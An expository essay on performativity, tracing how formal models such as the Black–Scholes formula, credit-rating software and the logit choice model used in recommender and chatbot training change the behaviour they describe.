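# Performativity of formal models of human behavior in AI systems

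## What it means for a model to change what it describes

Performativity is the effect that a model or description has on the thing it describes when people or machines use it. The term comes from the philosophy of language, and sociologists adopted it in the 1990s to ask whether economics changes the economies it studies. The same question arises for AI systems because many of them contain formal models of choice, which are mathematical rules that describe how a person's options, preferences and beliefs produce a choice.

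Suppose a video service ranks clips on the assumption that people want what they click. A new user, bored one evening, clicks on a clip about restoring old axes. The software moves axe restoration up her list and other things down, and over the next month she clicks on many more clips about axes. If the company checks the ranking model against her record, the model will appear accurate, but its rankings helped produce that record.

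Her click log would look the same under several explanations. She may have liked this sort of thing all along, so that the model described her correctly. She may be clicking on axe videos because the service shows her little else, in which case the model has changed what she does but not what she wants. Or a month of axe videos may have given her a taste for them that she did not have before.

### From Austin's utterances to Callon's markets

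The philosopher J. L. Austin coined "performative" for utterances that do something instead of reporting something. Saying "I apologize" in the right setting, for example, is itself the apology. Austin first contrasted such utterances with statements of fact, such as "the door is open". *But what is ‘Performativity of Science’?* (Ortmann, 2026) recounts that Austin then gave up this contrast because stating a fact also does something, such as informing or warning someone. He instead distinguished what a speaker does in saying something from what the speaker brings about by saying it. Saying "I bet you sixpence" makes a bet by convention. The words may also offend the listener, but that effect is not established by convention.

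The French sociologist Michel Callon applied the idea to economics. In his *Introduction* to the collection *The Laws of the Markets*, Callon (1998) wrote that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy". He used "economics" broadly, to include the practical work of analyzing markets and equipping them with tools as well as the university subject.

Callon's main example was the calculating person of economic theory. To calculate a decision, he pointed out, someone needs a list of the possible states of the world, a ranking of those states, and some idea of which actions lead to which states. He thought people could do this when they had the right equipment, which includes figures, written records and instruments as well as other people. He didn't think they carried it all in their heads, or that some cultures produce calculators and others don't. After the Second World War, Japanese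 businesses changed the way they calculated, towards cooperation and the long term, and he held that culture could not explain even that modest shift. In a passage that *Economic Sociology, Homo Economicus, and Performativity of Economics* (2018) reproduces, Callon wrote that homo economicus, often dismissed as a fiction, "really does exist", though never in a natural state. He exists where such equipment, which Callon called prostheses, helps him calculate, and economics supplies most of it. For example, a shopper can do something close to what the textbook describes when every label shows a price per kilo, but mostly can't without those labels.

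### MacKenzie's four grades

Callon's claim leaves open how much economics changes, and in which direction. The Edinburgh sociologist Donald MacKenzie supplied the missing distinctions. MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, defined four grades of performativity:

- Generic performativity: people outside the academy use the model. American officials used game theory in auctions of radio spectrum, which, on one reading that MacKenzie cites, came out much as they would have without it.
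- Effective performativity: the use makes a difference to what happens. A law school starts spending money on whatever a published ranking counts.
- Barnesian performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes: the use makes the world more like the model. Option prices moved closer to the Black–Scholes formula after traders took it up.
- Counterperformativity: the use makes the world less like the model. A navigation app predicts that a side street will be empty, sends its drivers down it, and fills it.

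Barnesian performativity and counterperformativity are both special cases of effective performativity, which is a special case of generic performativity. Evidence that a system changes behavior therefore doesn't prove that it makes its own model more accurate. A platform could change its users a great deal in ways its model of them doesn't describe.

MacKenzie chose not to use Robert K. Merton's older phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy", for two reasons that also apply to software. The phrase implies that a model takes effect through people's belief in it, but a model built into an algorithm or a routine can affect people who doubt it or have never heard of it. The phrase also suggests that any false claim could become true if enough people accepted it, which MacKenzie denied. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published a formula that gave double the right value, traders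 who relied on it would have lost money, others would have traded against them, and the formula would have fallen out of use.

It is harder to say what would correct the model in the case of the axe videos, because nobody earns a riskless profit by showing that the user would rather watch something else. A rival service might win her away, but only if she tries it, and by then she may have come to like axe videos.

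### A claim about causes

The philosopher Uskali Mäki thought that sociologists, by borrowing Austin's word, had invited the mistaken idea that uttering a theory makes it true. Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, separated constitution from causation. Saying "I promise" constitutes a promise, whereas publishing a pricing formula can only cause prices to move, through people learning the formula, arguing for it, calculating with it and trading on it. Mäki added that a promise is complete once made, while Barnesian performativity requires only that the world come somewhat closer to the model. He wanted the word returned to its original use.

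Ortmann accepts the point about causes but rejects the reading of Austin, who also counted what people bring about by speaking. Suppose an economist states that a bank is unstable. Customers believe it and withdraw their money, which makes the bank less stable. The economist's statement works through what the customers decide to do, whereas a public official might have the power to make the bank insolvent by declaring it so. Ortmann calls this effect through customers "reflexive" performativity, in which a statement affects the thing it describes, and this bears on whether the statement is true. The category covers both MacKenzie's Barnesian grade and its opposite. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford similarly allow that a model does things as an utterance does, though "in quite a different way".

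The remaining disagreement is mostly about who gets to define "performativity". MacKenzie treats Barnesian performativity as a matter of historical causation, and he warns that a market's movement towards a model is consistent with performativity but doesn't prove it, because something else may have moved the market. For an AI system, the claim therefore needs two comparisons, and the axe viewer's click log provides neither. The first is between people's behavior with the system and their behavior without it. The second shows whether the difference brought them closer to the system's model of them or took them further away.

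### What changes, and whether anyone has to intend it

By the 2020s scholars were applying the word to gender, school inspection, architecture and much else. Unal, Polillo and colleagues (2025), in *The modes of performativity*, a review that counts MacKenzie among its authors, worked through 3,532 publications with the word in their titles and proposed a common scheme. Performativity, on their account, always starts from a representation, such as a theory, a ranking or a category. Putting the representation to work alters one or more of four things:

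- devices, such as the non-binding price quotations with which cotton merchants test a market;
- actors, as when norms of gender form the people who live under them;
- other representations, as when national accounts turned "the economy" into an object that further statistics could describe;
- networks of relations.

Their network example, from the sociologist Kieran Healy, is the closest to the video service. According to network theory, two people with a friend in common tend to become friends. Facebook's "people you may know" feature recommends such pairs to each other, which helps produce the closed triangles that the theory predicts.

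Unal and colleagues insist that devices and people act, but only representations, once someone uses them, are performative. In the video service, the performative element is the assumption that clicks show what users want, and the ranking software carries it. This scheme helps locate a change but is little help in determining its direction. Unal and colleagues leave counterperformativity largely to future research, and describe it as effects that undermine or diverge from an intervention's goals. This is looser than MacKenzie's definition, which distinguishes missing those goals from making people resemble the model less. The distinction matters for AI because a service could miss every goal its owners set while its users came to resemble its model more closely.

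Dean Curran, a sociologist at the University of Calgary, has criticized this literature for a decade. In *Representation As Intervention*, Curran (2016) granted that economists' analyses influence economic life. In a later paper, *From Performativity to Representation as Intervention*, he argued that talk of performativity conflates a theory with what it describes, and so misses economic processes that the models leave out. He also argued against the 2025 review that performativity requires human intention, meaning that someone has to understand a description and act on it.

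In *Representation and performativity, distributed*, Caliskan, MacKenzie and colleagues (2026) reply with the examples of algorithmic pricing and automated credit, where no one consciously grasps anything at the moment of action. They argue that people's reflection on how others describe them is one of four ways a representation can change what it describes. They also argue that a whole arrangement of people and machines, rather than a single mind, maintains what a representation is about.

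The example of the axe viewer supports the reply on intention. The ranking model can change what she watches even if she has no idea it exists. The engineers did have intentions when they wrote the software, and a viewer who knows how the ranking works may click differently from one who doesn't, so intention can affect the outcome but isn't required for it. Still, Curran's earlier warning seems to merit more attention than it gets. If "what she wants" comes to mean whatever the model infers from her clicks, the model can never be wrong about whether she wants to watch axe videos.

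### Where an AI system holds its model of people

In his January 2026 essay *How Performativity Works Across Disciplines*, Caliskan argues that AI systems increasingly drive performativity because they generate scores, predictions and recommendations at scale and build them into devices. He does not test this claim on a particular system. A test would first have to establish where the system holds its model of people, because there are three possible places and the model reaches the user differently from each.

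The most familiar model of human behavior in an AI system is its model of the user. A music service, for example, can represent each listener's taste as a list of numbers and use it to predict which song she will play next. The model affects her through the songs the service then offers. If the model is wrong, she can still skip the song.

A model of people can also be part of a system's objective, the quantity that training pushes the system to increase. Developers train chat assistants partly on people's judgments of which answer is better. To turn those judgments into a score, they need an assumption about how preferences produce choices. They commonly use the logit choice model, under which people usually but not always pick the option they prefer. This assumption helps determine how the finished assistant answers every user, including those who never rated anything, even if the assistant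 holds no profile of anyone.

The remaining place is the system's own decision rule when it acts for someone. A shopping agent might pick whatever has the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. It would then buy like the textbook consumer even if its owner never had. Sales records would look more like economic theory although no person had changed, so there would be Barnesian performativity in the market but not in the person. This also goes a step beyond Callon's 1998 argument, because here the prosthesis does the calculating in the person's place.

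One product can combine all of these. A shopping assistant might infer its owner's tastes from past orders, have learned its manner from other people's ratings, and choose between offers by expected utility. Evidence that her tastes came to match what the assistant inferred would not show what effect its buying rule has.

### Estimate and form

A model's estimate is a claim about a particular person, such as that she likes jazz. Its form is the set of assumptions it applies to everyone, such as that tastes are stable and that choices reveal them. Using the model may make the estimate true without making the assumptions true, or vice versa.

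Suppose a music service uses a model that assumes tastes are stable, and it wrongly estimates that a listener likes jazz. It plays her jazz for a year, and she grows fond of it. The estimate is now true, but the model's assumption is false, because her taste changed. If her tastes had been stable, the estimate would have stayed wrong.

Suppose a price-comparison app uses a model that assumes every user trades price against quality at a steady rate. The app estimates that one man cares about almost nothing but price. Until now he has bought on impulse, and his purchases have been inconsistent. The app lists prices beside test scores, which leads him to compare them. Within a few months he does trade price against quality at a steady rate, but he cares about quality and pays extra for it. Using the app has made the model's general form true of him, but its estimate of his rate is wrong.

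Claims that recommender systems fulfil their own predictions are mostly about a model's estimates, while the claim that AI is turning people into economic man is about the model's form. A company that tracks only how often it predicts the next choice correctly would count the jazz listener as a success. It would count the careful shopper as a failure, at least until it revised its estimate, even though he, not the jazz listener, has come to choose the way its theory says people do.

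## What happened when economic theory was put to use

The best-documented case of an economic model changing what it describes is in the options market. An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to trade something at a fixed price (the strike price) on or before a set date. A call is a right to buy and a put is a right to sell. Someone who expects a $100 share to rise might pay $6 for a three-month call with a strike price of $100. If the share reaches $115, the call is worth $15. If the share falls, she loses only her $6.

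For most of their history, options had a poor reputation because buying one looked much like placing a bet. Britain and France both banned them for long periods, but traders in both countries kept trading them. During the campaign to open an options exchange in Chicago, one American regulator still compared them to "marijuana and thalidomide", as MacKenzie and Bamford recount in New Left Review. There was also no settled way to work out what an option should cost.

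### The formula and its assumptions

In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published an answer, which their colleague Robert C. Merton rebuilt on different foundations. Merton's version starts from a substitute for the option. Suppose a trader can hold a mixture of shares and borrowed cash, adjusting it continuously, so that it pays exactly what the call pays whatever the share does. The call and the mixture must then cost the same. If they didn't, someone could buy the cheaper, sell the dearer and keep the difference without risk, which is what traders call arbitrage. The price of the option is therefore the cost of running the mixture, and nobody's hopes for the share come into it. For a simple call on a share that pays no dividend, the result is:

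C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

C is the price of the call, S the price of the share, K the strike price, T the time left in years and r the riskless rate of interest. N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. σ is the share's volatility, meaning how much its price fluctuates in a year. A trader can look up or closely approximate everything except σ.

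If the interest rate is set to zero for simplicity, the formula prices the three-month call on the $100 share at $5.98 with a volatility of 30 percent and at $7.97 with 40 percent. A trader can also run the formula backwards to get the volatility from the price. If the call is selling for $7.97, its implied volatility is 40 percent, whatever anyone believes about the share. Implied volatility gave traders a single number for comparing dozens of contracts with different strike prices and expiry dates, and they soon talked of buying and selling volatility.

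Implied volatility also provides the model's most testable prediction. Volatility is a property of the share, so all options on one share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, and a graph of implied volatility against strike price should be a flat line.

The derivation makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the share price follows a lognormal random walk, in which each change is independent of the last and very large jumps almost never happen. It also assumes that trading costs nothing, that anyone can borrow any amount at the riskless rate, and that there is no penalty for short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price). *An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) calls the assumptions about market conditions "wildly unrealistic" for the year the derivation was published. Commissions were high then, a Federal Reserve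 rule known as Regulation T stopped investors from buying shares entirely on credit, and short sellers usually lost some or all of the interest on the money they raised.

### Chicago from 1973 to 1987

The Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first exchange devoted to options, opened on April 26, 1973. Mathew Gladstein, a trader at the investment bank Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, had hired Scholes and Merton to supply theoretical prices for the first morning. Calls traded 30 to 40 percent above those prices. For an option like the one in the example, a gap of that size means that traders are pricing the share as if it were roughly a third more volatile than the model's user thinks it is. Gladstein phoned Scholes and said, "Your model is a joke." Scholes and Merton checked their work and stood by it, so Gladstein asked his firm for more money to sell options at these higher prices.

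By the second half of the decade the gap had become too small to matter economically. MacKenzie attributes this partly to Black's business of selling sheets of theoretical prices, which traders could carry onto the exchange floor. Subscribers' first instructions included how to "spread". Suppose one call on a share has an implied volatility of 25 percent and another, with a different strike price, has 35 percent. The spreader buys the first and sells the second. He is largely protected if the share moves, since gains on one option tend to offset losses on the other, and he profits if the two implied volatilities converge. His trades help bring them together, because buying raises the first option's price and selling lowers the second's. With enough spreaders, the graph of implied volatility becomes flat.

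The financial economist Mark Rubinstein ran the most thorough early tests, using the exchange's records for its 30 most active classes of option between August 1976 and August 1978. He had to decide what counted as a price. While Polaroid's shares stayed at $37.50, for example, the same call on them traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50. Rubinstein used weighted averages and left out the first and last 1,000 seconds of each trading day, when he thought prices were artificial. He then checked, in essence, whether the graph of implied volatility was flat, and the model broadly passed.

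Rubinstein was therefore testing for the discrepancies that spreaders made money by removing. MacKenzie conjectures that the model passed its main test partly because traders had been using it, which would make this a case of Barnesian performativity.

Some of the assumptions became more realistic too. Regulators began to let options dealers hedge (offset their risk by trading the shares) with entirely borrowed money if their holdings stayed close to the amount the theory prescribed. MacKenzie points out that they were using the model to bring about one of its own assumptions. Large banks indirectly came close to the assumption that trading costs nothing. They could use the model's methods to break down the risks of thousands of contracts, find that most of them cancelled out, and trade only to cover the rest. The exchange's lawyer, Burton Rissman, also credited the theory with ending the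 talk of gambling, which helped a large and liquid market to develop.

### The crash and the skew

The same mathematics supported a product that may have had the opposite effect. In 1976 Hayne Leland, a financial economist at Berkeley, realized that investors who wanted protection against a fall could maintain the mixture of assets that imitates a put instead of buying puts, which were expensive. Several firms sold this service to large institutions as "portfolio insurance".

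To imitate a put, an investor has to sell more as prices fall. Suppose a fund holds an index standing at 100 and wants one year's protection below 90. If volatility is 20 percent and interest is zero, the fund should, under the theory, sell 27 percent of its holding at the outset. The total share sold rises to 46 percent if the index drops to 90, and to 69 percent if it drops to 80. This is harmless for one small fund, because its sales don't move the market, and the derivation assumes the same of every user. When many large funds follow the rule, their sales push prices down, and the rule then requires them to sell more. Traders call this a gamma trap, after the Greek letter for the rate at which the required hedge changes.

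On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 percent, its worst day ever. The broader S&P 500 index fell 20 percent, and futures on it fell 29 percent. These futures, which are contracts to buy or sell the index later at a fixed price, were the insurers' main instrument. Jens Jackwerth and Rubinstein later calculated that if prices followed a lognormal random walk, a fall like the one in the futures would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁶⁰. According to Leland, his firm's futures trader warned that day that making all the sales the method required would drive prices to zero.

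MacKenzie thinks it is impossible to determine how much of the fall the insurers caused, so the claim of counterperformativity is conditional. To the extent that their selling deepened the crash, use of the model made the model's description of how share prices move less accurate.

The effect on option prices is much clearer. Cboe's *Dawn of a New Era Brings on the Existence of Skew* reports almost no skew in the first four years of index options trading, from 1983. A put 5 percent below the market cost about as much as a call 5 percent above it. Since the 1987 crash, options that protect against a fall have had markedly higher implied volatilities than the model allows, and the skew has never disappeared. Traders had learned that crashes happen, but MacKenzie cites work by Jackwerth that found the skew too large to be explained by a more realistic estimate of the likelihood of crashes. MacKenzie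 tentatively suggests that the extra cost of these options works as the market's collective defense against another collapse.

The Options Clearing Corporation chose its model for the effect that using it would have. The corporation stands between the buyer and seller of every exchange-traded option in the United States, and it collects deposits in case one of them can't pay. If it sets those deposits using a normal distribution, one extreme day sharply raises its estimate of volatility. It then demands much more cash from traders while the market is in turmoil, and their forced sales add to the turmoil. By 1999 it had switched to a family of distributions in which extreme days are much more common, so that a single one hardly changes the estimates. MacKenzie and Bamford call this deliberate counterperformativity, because the corporation assumed that catastrophes are frequent in order to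 make them less likely. They report the corporation's reasoning but no measured result, so whether the change worked remains open.

### The gaming of credit ratings

Portfolio insurers made the model less accurate by following it. Other models became less accurate in the years before the financial crisis of 2007–08 because banks looked for whatever those models left out.

Credit-rating agencies grade debts from AAA downwards. The grades mattered because many institutions could hold only highly rated debt, and because regulators used them to decide how much capital a bank needed. From the 1980s onwards the agencies also rated packages of debt, some containing several thousand mortgages. They used mathematical models to do this, published the models' details, and let the banks that built the packages download the software.

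A bank could therefore test a pool of debts before submitting it for rating. It would run the agency's software on the pool, swap some of the debts for others that paid more interest, and repeat this until it had the highest-yielding pool that still earned the ratings it wanted. Two of MacKenzie's interviewees had helped build systems that did this automatically. Debts pay more interest mainly because they are riskier, so seeking the highest yield at a given rating amounted to seeking the riskiest pool that could still get that rating. The mix of ratings stayed much the same from year to year while the debts behind them got worse. Lenders now had a ready buyer for bad mortgages and made more of them.

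MacKenzie and Bamford compare the default rates that Standard & Poor's assumed in 2006 for securities backed by subprime mortgages with the actual rates, which were around a hundred times higher. They consider the agency's assumptions defensible on the evidence up to that point. But they argue that banks could then optimize against these assumptions, which made possible securities to which the assumptions no longer applied.

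The mechanism is convincing, but the hundredfold figure doesn't measure its effect alone, because house prices collapsed in the same years. Even honestly assembled pools of mortgages would have defaulted far more often than anyone had assumed. Isolating the effect of the gaming would require comparing packages of the same rating and date that were built with and without the software.

### Was the formula simply right?

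In *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), MacKenzie and Yuval Millo made the original case for performativity in the options market. They argued that the theory succeeded because markets changed to suit its assumptions and because traders used it in arbitrage, not because it had discovered price patterns already there. This is hard to prove because the formula appeared in the same year that the exchange opened, and the exchange brought changes of its own. Before 1973 an American stock option was a one-off contract, often sold by a professional to a member of the public who had no easy way to compare prices. The Chicago exchange standardized the contracts, and professionals competed on both sides. Over the following years commissions fell, and computers and communications got faster. Any of these changes might have lowered the prices of overpriced options.

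Scholes's student Dan Galai found that Chicago prices were at first further from the model than prices in the old New York market had been. This is evidence against the new exchange being the whole explanation, because standardized contracts alone didn't immediately bring prices into line with the model. However, competition may have needed a few years to do so.

Healy, the sociologist cited earlier on Facebook's friend recommendations, raised two doubts in a 2006 essay on MacKenzie's book. He thought much of what the book describes was ordinary institution-building, such as lobbying regulators and recruiting respectable economists, which sociologists could already explain without a new word. The exception was the spreading mechanism, which he admired, but he didn't think the overlap between how traders used the formula and how Rubinstein tested it was enough to explain the formula's success.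 A wrong formula, such as the one with the algebra mistake in MacKenzie's example, would have had the same overlap, but traders would have lost money with it and soon dropped or corrected it. Healy saw the formula as a genuine discovery about how trading worked, and once traders knew it, they could no longer trade in the old way. By the time of *The Performativity of Networks*, he judged the evidence quite good for the weaker versions of performativity and circumstantial for the strong one.

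This seems right, but it accepts much of MacKenzie's argument, since he never claimed that any formula would become accurate if traders used it. He cites the history after 1987 against the suggestion that Black–Scholes is just the correct way to price options and that traders gradually learned it. Traders stopped believing the formula all at once and have priced options differently ever since, which would be odd if they had been learning the truth.

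Evidence from older markets suggests that competent traders could get close to the right level of option prices before the Black-Scholes formula existed. John Maynard Keynes traded options on tin and copper in London between the wars, at prices that were on average as efficient as those in modern markets, according to the Economic History Society's *Did efficient options pricing lead or follow the development of the Black-Scholes-Merton model?* Sotiropoulos and Rutterford's *Performativity and Financial Markets* uses pamphlets from the late nineteenth century to reconstruct the systematic techniques that London investors used to price options. The fall in option prices towards the model's values in the 1970s is therefore weak evidence that the model caused the fall.

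The pattern across strike prices is more informative. Mixon (2009), in *Option markets and implied volatility*, compared modern prices with nineteenth-century ones, which VoxEU traces to the American over-the-counter market of the 1870s. The level of prices is now much closer to the model's, but the regularities in implied volatility, including the skew, are qualitatively the same in both periods. Mixon concludes that modern models and exchanges haven't fundamentally changed how traders price options. His result may support MacKenzie more than that conclusion suggests. If traders produced a skew in the 1870s, before the formula existed, and again after 1987, when they had stopped trusting it, then the flat line of the years between looks like the exception. It coincides with the period when spreaders were using Black's sheets to remove discrepancies in implied volatility. This is still a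 correlation across markets that differed in many other ways, but standard contracts and cheap trading explain the pattern less well, because both continued after the crash, when the flat line disappeared.

In *On Performativity*, the economist Nicolas Brisset (2017) argues that the model never became self-fulfilling, even in the years before the crash. He takes October 1987 as empirical proof that the financial world never fitted the model's underlying theory. MacKenzie agrees in part. He lists the lognormal random walk as the one assumption that did not become more true, and the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had been arguing since the 1960s that extreme price changes were far too common for it. But a crash in 1987 can't show that option prices failed to match the formula in 1977, when Rubinstein's records show that by and large they did. Brisset and MacKenzie are partly talking about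 different things, the model's form and its estimates. For about a decade, use of the model helped bring its estimates of option prices close to the actual prices. Its assumption about how share prices move, which is part of its form, stayed false throughout, and eventually the estimates stopped matching as well.

### Does theory change people as well as prices?

None of this required the traders in Chicago to change their motives, since they wanted to make money both before and after the formula was introduced. A theory can even bring people's behavior closer to what it predicts without their doing any of the reasoning it describes. The Capital Asset Pricing Model, a standard theory of share prices, implied that all investors hold risky assets in the same proportions, which was plainly untrue. Index funds, which were inspired by financial economics and hold the whole market, have since brought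 it closer to being true. A saver who puts her pension into one now invests much as she should under the theory, perhaps without ever having compared two shares.

MacKenzie proposed a test of whether the people themselves had changed. A purely self-interested person won't give time or money to a cause that benefits everyone in the group, because he gets the benefit whether he contributes or not. If finance had turned its practitioners into homo economicus, they would have lost the ability to act together. They hadn't lost it, since the founding of the Chicago exchange depended on people who donated their time.

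The organizational scholars Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton (2005), in *Economics Language and Assumptions*, made the broader claim that economics does change people. They argued that a theory of self-interest can make itself true, whether or not it was true to begin with, in three ways. Organizations build the theory into their designs, for instance by monitoring employees and paying them by results on the assumption that they will otherwise shirk, which leaves employees little room to show that they wouldn't. People come to regard self-interest as normal and hide their other motives. And the language of economics affects how people interpret their situation. An experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, illustrates the third way. Students played a game in which each could cooperate or take advantage of the other. About two thirds cooperated when the experimenters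 called it the Community Game, and about one third did when they called it the Wall Street Game, although the payoffs were identical.

Felin and Foss (2009), in *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-Fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics*, replied that a false theory cannot sustain itself for long. They argued that reality and human nature limit what people can be led to believe and do, and that those who act on a false theory end up worse off. In their view, theories such as the option formula caught on because they were substantially true.

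Felin and Foss's argument that false theories have limits is largely persuasive for option prices, because a mistake there costs its user money and hands it to someone else. It is less persuasive for a workplace. A manager who wrongly thinks that his staff are lazy, and watches them closely, may find that they stop doing anything unless he is watching. This loss does not show up in his accounts, and no rival earns a riskless profit from his mistake. False theories do have limits, but how soon a theory reaches them depends on whether anyone is in a position to notice the error and gain from correcting it.

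The name of a game changes behavior for only a few minutes, so researchers looking for a more lasting effect have mostly studied economics students, who spend years with the theory. Early results suggested that these students cooperate less than other people. Marwell and Ames (1981), in *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?*, gave people tokens that they could keep or put into a fund that paid out to the whole group. Graduate students in economics contributed 20 percent of their tokens on average, compared with 49 percent for the other subjects. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, had Cornell students play a prisoner's dilemma for money, in which each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if neither betrays than if both do. Economics majors betrayed their partners 60 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for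 other students.

Neither comparison can show that the teaching caused the large gap of 20 or 30 percentage points, because selfish people may choose economics. Carter and Irons (1991), in *Are Economists Different, and If So, Why?*, used a game in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Economics students drove harder bargains, even those who had just started the subject. Frank, Gilovich and Regan had anticipated the objection and reported that other students became more cooperative as they approached graduation, while economics majors hardly did. This hints at some effect of training, but they compared different students in different years rather than following the same ones.

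Better studies follow the same people over time, and several use real money outside the laboratory. Every semester, the University of Zurich asks students whether they want to give a few francs to two funds for students in need. Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, used the donation records and found that the economics students who gave less were already doing so before their first lecture, and that the gap didn't widen as they studied. At the University of Washington, students could donate to two causes when they registered. Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or Indoctrination*, also found that economics majors were less likely to give from the start, but that students from other departments became less likely to give after taking an introductory economics course. Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2021), in *Does Economics Make You Selfish?*,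 measured generosity in paid experiments before and after intermediate microeconomics courses and compared the changes with those among students not taking one. They found no discernible effect on selfishness or on how selfish students thought other people were.

The large early gaps therefore seem to result mostly from who chooses to study economics. A first course may have some effect on people who would not otherwise have met these ideas, but the evidence for that is thin, and one semester does not appear to make generous students purely self-interested.

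Economics training can still change the decisions of people who have authority over others. From 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne ran an intensive two-week economics course for American federal judges, and almost half of them eventually attended. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2022), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, linked attendance to the published opinions of the federal appeals courts and to about a million criminal sentences. They compared judges' decisions before and after the course with those of colleagues who hadn't attended. Because courts assign cases more or less at random, easier or harder cases can't explain the differences. After attending, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed harsher criminal sentences. Judges chose whether and when to attend, so the study is not quite an experiment, but its evidence is considerably stronger than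 a comparison of economics majors with everyone else.

The judges had learned a model of other people, in which a would-be offender weighs the likely punishment against the gain, and they sentenced accordingly. They had not become more selfish themselves. This is effective performativity, because using the theory changed what happened in court. It was also Barnesian if the longer sentences led defendants or anyone else to weigh crime as the model supposes, but sentencing records cannot show whether they did.

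## The models of human choice built into AI systems

In an AI system, the model of people is a formula or a set of trained weights, and the software applies it to everyone, whereas any of the judges on Henry Manne's course could set aside their model of the would-be offender for a particular defendant. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces most such models to revealed preference, the economic idea that people choose what they prefer, so an observer can infer their preferences from their choices. Theorems, including a famous one by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, show that anyone whose choices obey certain rules of consistency acts as if she were maximizing a single number, her utility.

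A designer who uses a person's past choices to decide what to show her next assumes that a higher number is good for her, which the theorems do not show.

### Predicted engagement

A recommender system picks a few items out of thousands or millions. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a basic method in which a model predicts a score for every pairing of user and item, and the system shows each user the items with the highest scores. Some models represent each user's taste and each item as lists of numbers, and calculate the score by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Suppose a listener's list is (2, 0.5). A quiet jazz record at (0.9, 0.2) scores 1.9 for her, and a loud rock record at (0.1, 1) scores 0.7. The software fits these numbers to records of past behavior, without anyone specifying that the first one relates to jazz.

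On the social network X, the scores come from predicted actions. According to the documentation that X (2026) published with the code for its main feed, a model estimates the probability that a user will take each of 15 actions on a post, such as liking it, replying to it, lingering over it or blocking its author. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds them up:

Score = Σ weight × P(action)

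Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, because X takes them as signs of dislike. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* dates the first release of this code to January 20, 2026. The approach is older. In 2023 X, then still named Twitter, became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

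The formula's weights encode the assumption that engagement reflects what the user wants, which no term represents directly. If a like counted 1 and a reply 10, a post with a 10 percent chance of a like and a 2 percent chance of a reply would score 0.3. It would beat a post with a 20 percent chance of a like and no chance of a reply, which would score 0.2, even if the reply would probably be angry. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) calls the assumption useful but imperfect, since clicks and views disproportionately record quick emotional reactions.

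Services rely on behavior partly because few people answer questions. When the film-rating site MovieLens asked members how much they expected to like films they hadn't seen, members left 98.8 percent of three million prompts unanswered. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found 551 cases in which a member made a forecast and then rated the film at least a day later. The forecasts correlated at 0.69 with the eventual ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger recommenders the researchers trained. The recommenders matched or beat the members' forecasts on old films with many ratings, and the trained ones were about as good as members at ranking one person's films.

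A forecast of this kind might fulfil itself if people rate a film highly because they said they would. Chen and colleagues could partly check this because some members had rated a film years earlier and then told the site that they hadn't seen it. These members' forecasts had a correlation of 0.67 with their old ratings, which the forecasts could not have influenced. However, the members may have partly remembered the films, so their forecasts may not be fully comparable to forecasts for unseen films.

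Other kinds of behavior can be a much weaker sign of people's opinions than ratings are. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people in 52 countries talked to four chatbots side by side without knowing which was which. The chatbot they rated highest was also the one they said they would pay the most for 72 percent of the time. Behavior such as which chatbot they wrote to first and how much they wrote matched their stated favorite only about 30 to 39 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for picking at random.

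### The logit model and the 80 percent

The usual rule for turning choices into amounts of preference is the logit choice model, which AI researchers also call Boltzmann rationality. It gives the probability of choosing option c as

P(c) = exp(β·U(c)) / Σ exp(β·U(c′))

where U is the utility of an option, the sum runs over all the options, and β expresses how reliably the person picks what she prefers. When β is 0 she chooses at random. If one of two options is better by 1 unit of utility, she picks it 73 percent of the time with a β of 1, and 99 percent of the time with a β of 5.

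With two options and a β of 1, the formula reduces to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[U(A) − U(B)]))

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the Bradley–Terry model in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Chess ratings use nearly the same formula.

Suppose a user picks A over B 80 percent of the time. The odds are 4 to 1, so the model infers a utility gap of ln 4, or about 1.39. It infers the same gap whether the user likes A better, has picked A for years without thinking about it, or always sees A first on the page.

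In the chatbot experiment, Kirk and colleagues shuffled the four chatbots' places on the screen, and people still ranked the one in the last position best 28.6 percent of the time. Its odds of being ranked best were 1.19 times those of the chatbot in the first position, equivalent to 0.17 units of utility in the logit model. Each additional 100 characters in a chatbot's opening reply multiplied its odds by 1.57, or 0.45 units, though longer replies may also be more useful. The researchers could measure the effect of position only because they had randomized it. If a service always puts its best guess at the top, its records can't be used to distinguish the effect of position from people's preferences.

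Choices alone don't determine β either. The data determine only the product of β and the gap, so a β of 2 and a gap of 0.69 fit the 80 percent just as well. So do a β of −1 and a gap of −1.39, which describe someone who prefers B but tends to pick what she likes less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations can't rule out such hypotheses. The modeler therefore has to assume that people are trying to get what they want.

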